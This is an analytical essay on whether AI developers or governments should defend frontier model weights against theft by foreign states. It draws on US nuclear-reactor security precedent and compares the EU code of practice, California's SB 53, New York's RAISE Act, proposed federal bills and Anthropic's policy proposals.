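A developer that excludes state attackers from its security claim in effect leaves its government to defend against them, but no government has publicly accepted responsibility for protecting model weights. The closest precedent is US nuclear law, which lets power companies leave defense against enemy attacks to the armed forces, under conditions that mostly don't hold for AI. Current AI laws mainly require developers to describe their security, although the EU's code of practice comes close to requiring more.

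### Company or government?

One argument for making governments responsible is that they can do things a company lawfully can't, such as tap a foreign agency's communications, expel its officers or threaten its government with sanctions. A company could spend all its revenue on security and still lose to an agency that has spent decades finding ways to break into systems, which is why RAND thought the highest level of security would need help from the national security community. A theft could also harm the whole country, so taxpayers have a reason to share the cost of preventing it.

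Critics can reply that the company chose to build the model that attackers want to steal, and keeps the profits from it. Anne Neuberger, for one, thinks the law should make AI companies do more. A developer that can't stop an intelligence service can train a less capable model, keep the weights at fewer sites or wait for better protection.

The two views are partly about different decisions. A government is better at fighting spies, but the developer decides whether to train the model before anyone can protect it. It would be reasonable to give governments most of the work of stopping states and still hold the developer responsible for training the model too early. But this division only works if the government has agreed to its part, and the NSA does not take on a new duty when Anthropic writes that a state's targeted programme is out of scope.

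### Enemy attacks on nuclear reactors

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who argued his own case, feared that Cuba might bomb them. He worried more about 1970 to 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running, than about 1967. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, told its hearing board to ignore the question. In September 1967 it made that practice a formal rule, 10 CFR 50.13.

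The one-sentence rule is still in force as *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), now under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over reactor licensing. Applicants do not have to provide "design features or other measures" specifically to protect a plant against attacks and sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

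Siegel challenged both the rule and the permits for Turkey Point, and lost. The D.C. Circuit's *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) sets out the Commission's three reasons for the exclusion:

- A civilian company cannot accurately predict how an enemy will attack, or design a plant to withstand it.
- The country has traditionally relied on the military for this, and all citizens share the burden.
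- Much of the relevant information is secret, and a public hearing is a bad place to discuss the rest.

The first reason is weaker for AI, because RAND has published 38 ways to steal model weights and a task force has drafted defences against the most capable states. The second depends on whether anyone fills the military's role. The third applies well, because the best information about foreign intelligence services is classified.

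The court decided only whether Congress had allowed the Commission to exclude enemy attacks, not whether Turkey Point was safe from Cuba. It found that Congress had given the Commission unusually broad discretion, and that the law's references to defence and public safety were mainly about other dangers, such as accidents. According to the court, the Commission had decided that making every applicant prove its plant safe from foreign enemies would "stifle utterly" civilian nuclear power. The court also said an applicant still had to prove the plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity".

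In the nuclear case, a public regulator made the exclusion under powers from Congress, invited written comments and defended the result in court. An AI developer can't claim the same authority for its own exclusions, because it writes them itself and benefits from them.

The *Siegel* precedent also concerns a different kind of attack. The rule covers "attacks and destructive acts" and doesn't mention theft. The D.C. Circuit said that one of Congress's aims was to keep privately held nuclear materials "secure against loss or diversion". Someone who steals weights wants a working copy, so weights are more like a store of bomb-grade material than like a reactor that an enemy wants to destroy. Even on its own terms, *Siegel* therefore gives little support to a developer that leaves protection against theft to the government.

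### The attacker a nuclear site must withstand

Nuclear companies still have to defend their sites against a serious attacker. The NRC describes that attacker in a design basis threat, which a site must be able to defend against "with high assurance". One design basis threat covers sabotage and another covers the theft of material that could go into a bomb.

The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, may have inside help and can strike through several entrances at once. They may also use cyberattacks and vehicle bombs on land or water. The number of attackers and their exact weapons appear only in restricted documents, which the NRC can update after reviewing threats with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. NRC staff analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks to set the size of the attacking force.

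The upper limit on the threat is the largest force that "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend" against. Several commenters suspected the NRC had set this limit to save companies money. The NRC replied that it is not allowed to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, and that it had relied on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards' weapons. By contrast, Anthropic's reasons for not promising SL4 include the disadvantage of falling behind competitors.

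The NRC also defines the attacker by capability, and says its rule "does not focus on the identity, sponsorship, or nationality" of attackers. A site must be ready for a team of the stated strength, whoever sent it. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not exclude a small, cheap theft from its security claim merely because a foreign government had paid for it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) handling of air attack shows how it divides responsibility for a threat that a private company can't defend against. About 820 of the 919 public comments asked for barriers such as a shield of steel beams and cables around each plant. The NRC refused to add air attack to the threat that plants must defend against, because shooting down an aircraft takes military weapons. But it had already ordered plants to prepare for the fires and explosions that a crash could cause, and it had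 rehearsed for such an attack with the Defense Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in a court brief that a ban on private anti-aircraft weapons doesn't explain why nuclear plants need no passive protection against air attack. A federal appeals court upheld the rule, which didn't require such protection, in 2009, but the objection is good and also applies to AI. A developer can't attack a foreign intelligence service's computers, but it can still limit how fast data leaves its own, as Anthropic does.

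### Which of these conditions does AI have?

The exclusion in nuclear security is tolerable because someone else is responsible for stopping the excluded attackers, a regulator decides what the company must do, and the company has a written description of the threat it must prepare for. Sites also undergo mock attacks, and their operators plan for the defence failing.

| Condition | US nuclear sites | Frontier AI developers |
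|---|---|---|
| A defender against excluded attackers | The armed forces and security agencies | No agency with a public duty to protect weights |
| A regulator that decides what to exclude | The NRC, subject to the courts | None in the US; the EU's AI Office can review a developer's choice |
| A written threat | A public rule with secret details drawn from intelligence | Each developer's own wording; RAND's grades are voluntary |
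| Tests against that threat | Mock attacks under the regulator's programme | Mostly tests that the developer arranges |
| Plans for a failed defence | Required measures to limit fires and radiation | No way to recall a copy |

AI most clearly lacks a defender assigned to stop state attacks. The 1967 notice described the country's defence and internal security forces as the basic safeguard against enemy attack. Those forces could defend a plant without the power company's help because an air force can detect an approaching bomber. A government can't detect someone copying weights inside a private network unless the company shares its logs, so even a willing agency would need access that no US law now gives it.

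The nuclear system also has a gap, because an attacker can be too strong for the design basis threat without being an enemy of the United States. The NRC thinks a fixed boundary between company and government duties is "neither possible nor desirable", and expects guards to resist as well as they can while police and federal forces respond. This plan is sensible for a siege, in which help can arrive before the attackers reach the reactor, but it is much less useful against a theft of model weights that the developer discovers six months later.

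The US government's publicly known help consists mostly of advice and testing. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI was about distillation rather than stolen weights. CAISI tests what models can do, which doesn't protect their weights. Government partners contributed to the draft SL5 standard. Nevo's government-owned data centres are still only a proposal. Agencies may also be helping in secret. If so, a developer could say that an agency has accepted a defined task without revealing how the agency does it.

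### The EU's code of practice

The EU comes closest to a written definition of the threat to AI. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies.

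Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security should stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities. The measure doesn't name states, but they belong in the goal if the signatory expects them to attack.

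Anthropic would find it hard to say that it doesn't expect states to try to steal its weights. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for lawmakers, describes frontier weights as high-value targets, "including for sophisticated state actors" (Anthropic, 2026). A developer could still argue that a particular model was too weak for any state to bother stealing, but that becomes less convincing with each new generation of models.

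ASL-3 raises a similar difficulty because it excludes employees with access to the weights, while the code mentions insiders. Anthropic has signed the code and states in its own policy that it handles legal requirements beyond that policy in separate documents, so it may have a broader Security Goal than its ASL-3 claim suggests. If it doesn't, excluding insiders is difficult to reconcile with Measure 6.1.

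The code requires a developer to do more than set an easy security goal and meet it. Its security must also be enough to make the risks from theft "acceptable", and a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If states are likely to steal the weights and the result could be catastrophic, meeting a goal that covers only criminals can't establish that the risks are acceptable.

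Each signatory must also send the regulator, the AI Office, a report. In it, the signatory must describe its Security Goal, explain how its defences meet the goal and say how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would fail, and an obvious one would be a state obtaining the weights. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary.

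The chapter on safety and security, also circulated separately as the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists measures that signatories must adopt or replace with equivalents. These measures include a register of every device that stores weights, encryption, limits on output, background checks and tests of staff integrity. Most would hinder a state to some degree, but the list doesn't require SL4 or any other fixed level. Signatories may also introduce security in stages as their models become more capable.

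METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a developer might use that freedom. The template draws mainly on the code, and its August version calls for SL3 before a company develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. That security goal would leave out capable states. METR warns that its example measures may be insufficient and may not fully follow the code, so the template is only weak evidence that the AI Office would accept such a goal.

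The code exempts any model less capable than one that people can freely download. This is reasonable, because a state would gain little by stealing such a model. Since open models trail closed ones by several months, the security duty for most models could lapse within about a year. But a model can be worse at programming than open models and still be better at biology, so the AI Office will have to decide which capabilities count.

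### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework that, as quoted by METR, "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of subjects, including securing unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't set a level of security or require protection against state-level attackers.

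SB 53 still gives a published claim some legal force. A developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised to stop state attackers but lacked the means to do so would take a legal risk that it could avoid by openly excluding them. The law therefore encourages honest exclusions, which are useful to readers but don't make the weights safer.

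The reporting duty covers a theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a state could take a model for secret research without the developer having to report it.

New York's RAISE Act came closer to addressing state-level attackers in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, which called for reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to SB 53. From January 2027 it will require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents, but it will not require them to be able to stop a state-level attacker.

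### Federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would each create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None had become law by early December 2026. The power to block models would apply to weight security if the regulator counted likely theft among a model's dangers.

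The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability might not cover theft by a state, because a weapons programme that uses a stolen model does so on purpose. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would come too late to prevent a theft during training or internal use.

Anthropic proposes a broader duty than either state law imposes. It wants large developers to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, with security "scaled to the consequences of compromise". They would describe their security programme publicly in general terms, give a government agency the details on request and test their defences regularly. The agency would learn what kinds of weakness the tests had found and whether the developer had fixed them. As the field matures, Anthropic would like government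 agencies to run or take part in some of these tests.

The proposal would also close California's reporting gap by requiring developers to report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

Anthropic names states as a threat but doesn't say which models need protection from them. Taken literally, "scaled to the consequences" would require very strong security for a model whose theft by a state could be catastrophic. To settle the matter, a legislature would have to specify which attackers the security must stop, or give a regulator the power to do so, as Congress did with nuclear plants.

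| Text | Duty concerning weights | Must the developer protect them from states? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Name the expected attackers, defend against them and keep the risk from theft acceptable | Yes, if it expects states to attack |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a description of its security | No |
| RAISE Act | Largely the same as SB 53, from January 2027 | No |
| Anthropic's proposal, not law | Match security to the consequences of theft | Unclear, because it names no level |

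### Actors outside a "credible governance regime"

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic suggests another way to decide which states a developer must defend against. For models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts, the level of security it recommends depends on the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime". This regime would enforce Anthropic's safety recommendations across the industry. Anthropic takes a similar approach to models that could automate research.

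The reasoning is that stolen weights are dangerous mainly because the thief can run them without safeguards. If the US and another country both required every developer to prevent catastrophic misuse, and inspectors could verify compliance, a company in the other country that stole an American model would still have to run it with safeguards. The theft would be a commercial loss but would add little to the risk of catastrophe.

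No such regime exists, so developers can't currently use the condition to exclude any attacker. If Anthropic's models crossed either threshold today, its recommendation would have to account for every capable state that might plausibly attack. The condition can't justify the exclusions in ASL-3.

A future regime would also have to bind organisations other than AI developers. Anthropic imagines third parties overseeing all relevant frontier developers and countries harmonising their rules. But an intelligence service isn't a frontier developer, and a law regulating a country's AI companies might not apply to its spies or its army. For the condition to work, governments would have to accept limits on what their own secret agencies could do with a model.

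Inspectors would then need a way to find stolen copies. They could visit the data centres that a country had declared, but its military could run the model somewhere else. A government that steals weights in secret has shown that it will break some rules, so its promise to follow the others is, on its own, weak evidence that it will. The regime would also have to last, because a country that left after five years could keep every copy it had taken, and better security from then on would protect only newer models.

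Someone must also decide when the regime has become credible. Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, but until such third parties exist, each developer would decide for itself. It would have a financial reason to decide early, because it could stop paying for defences against any state it treated as bound by the regime. It would be safer to keep those defences until inspectors had shown in realistic trials that they could find a hidden copy of the weights.
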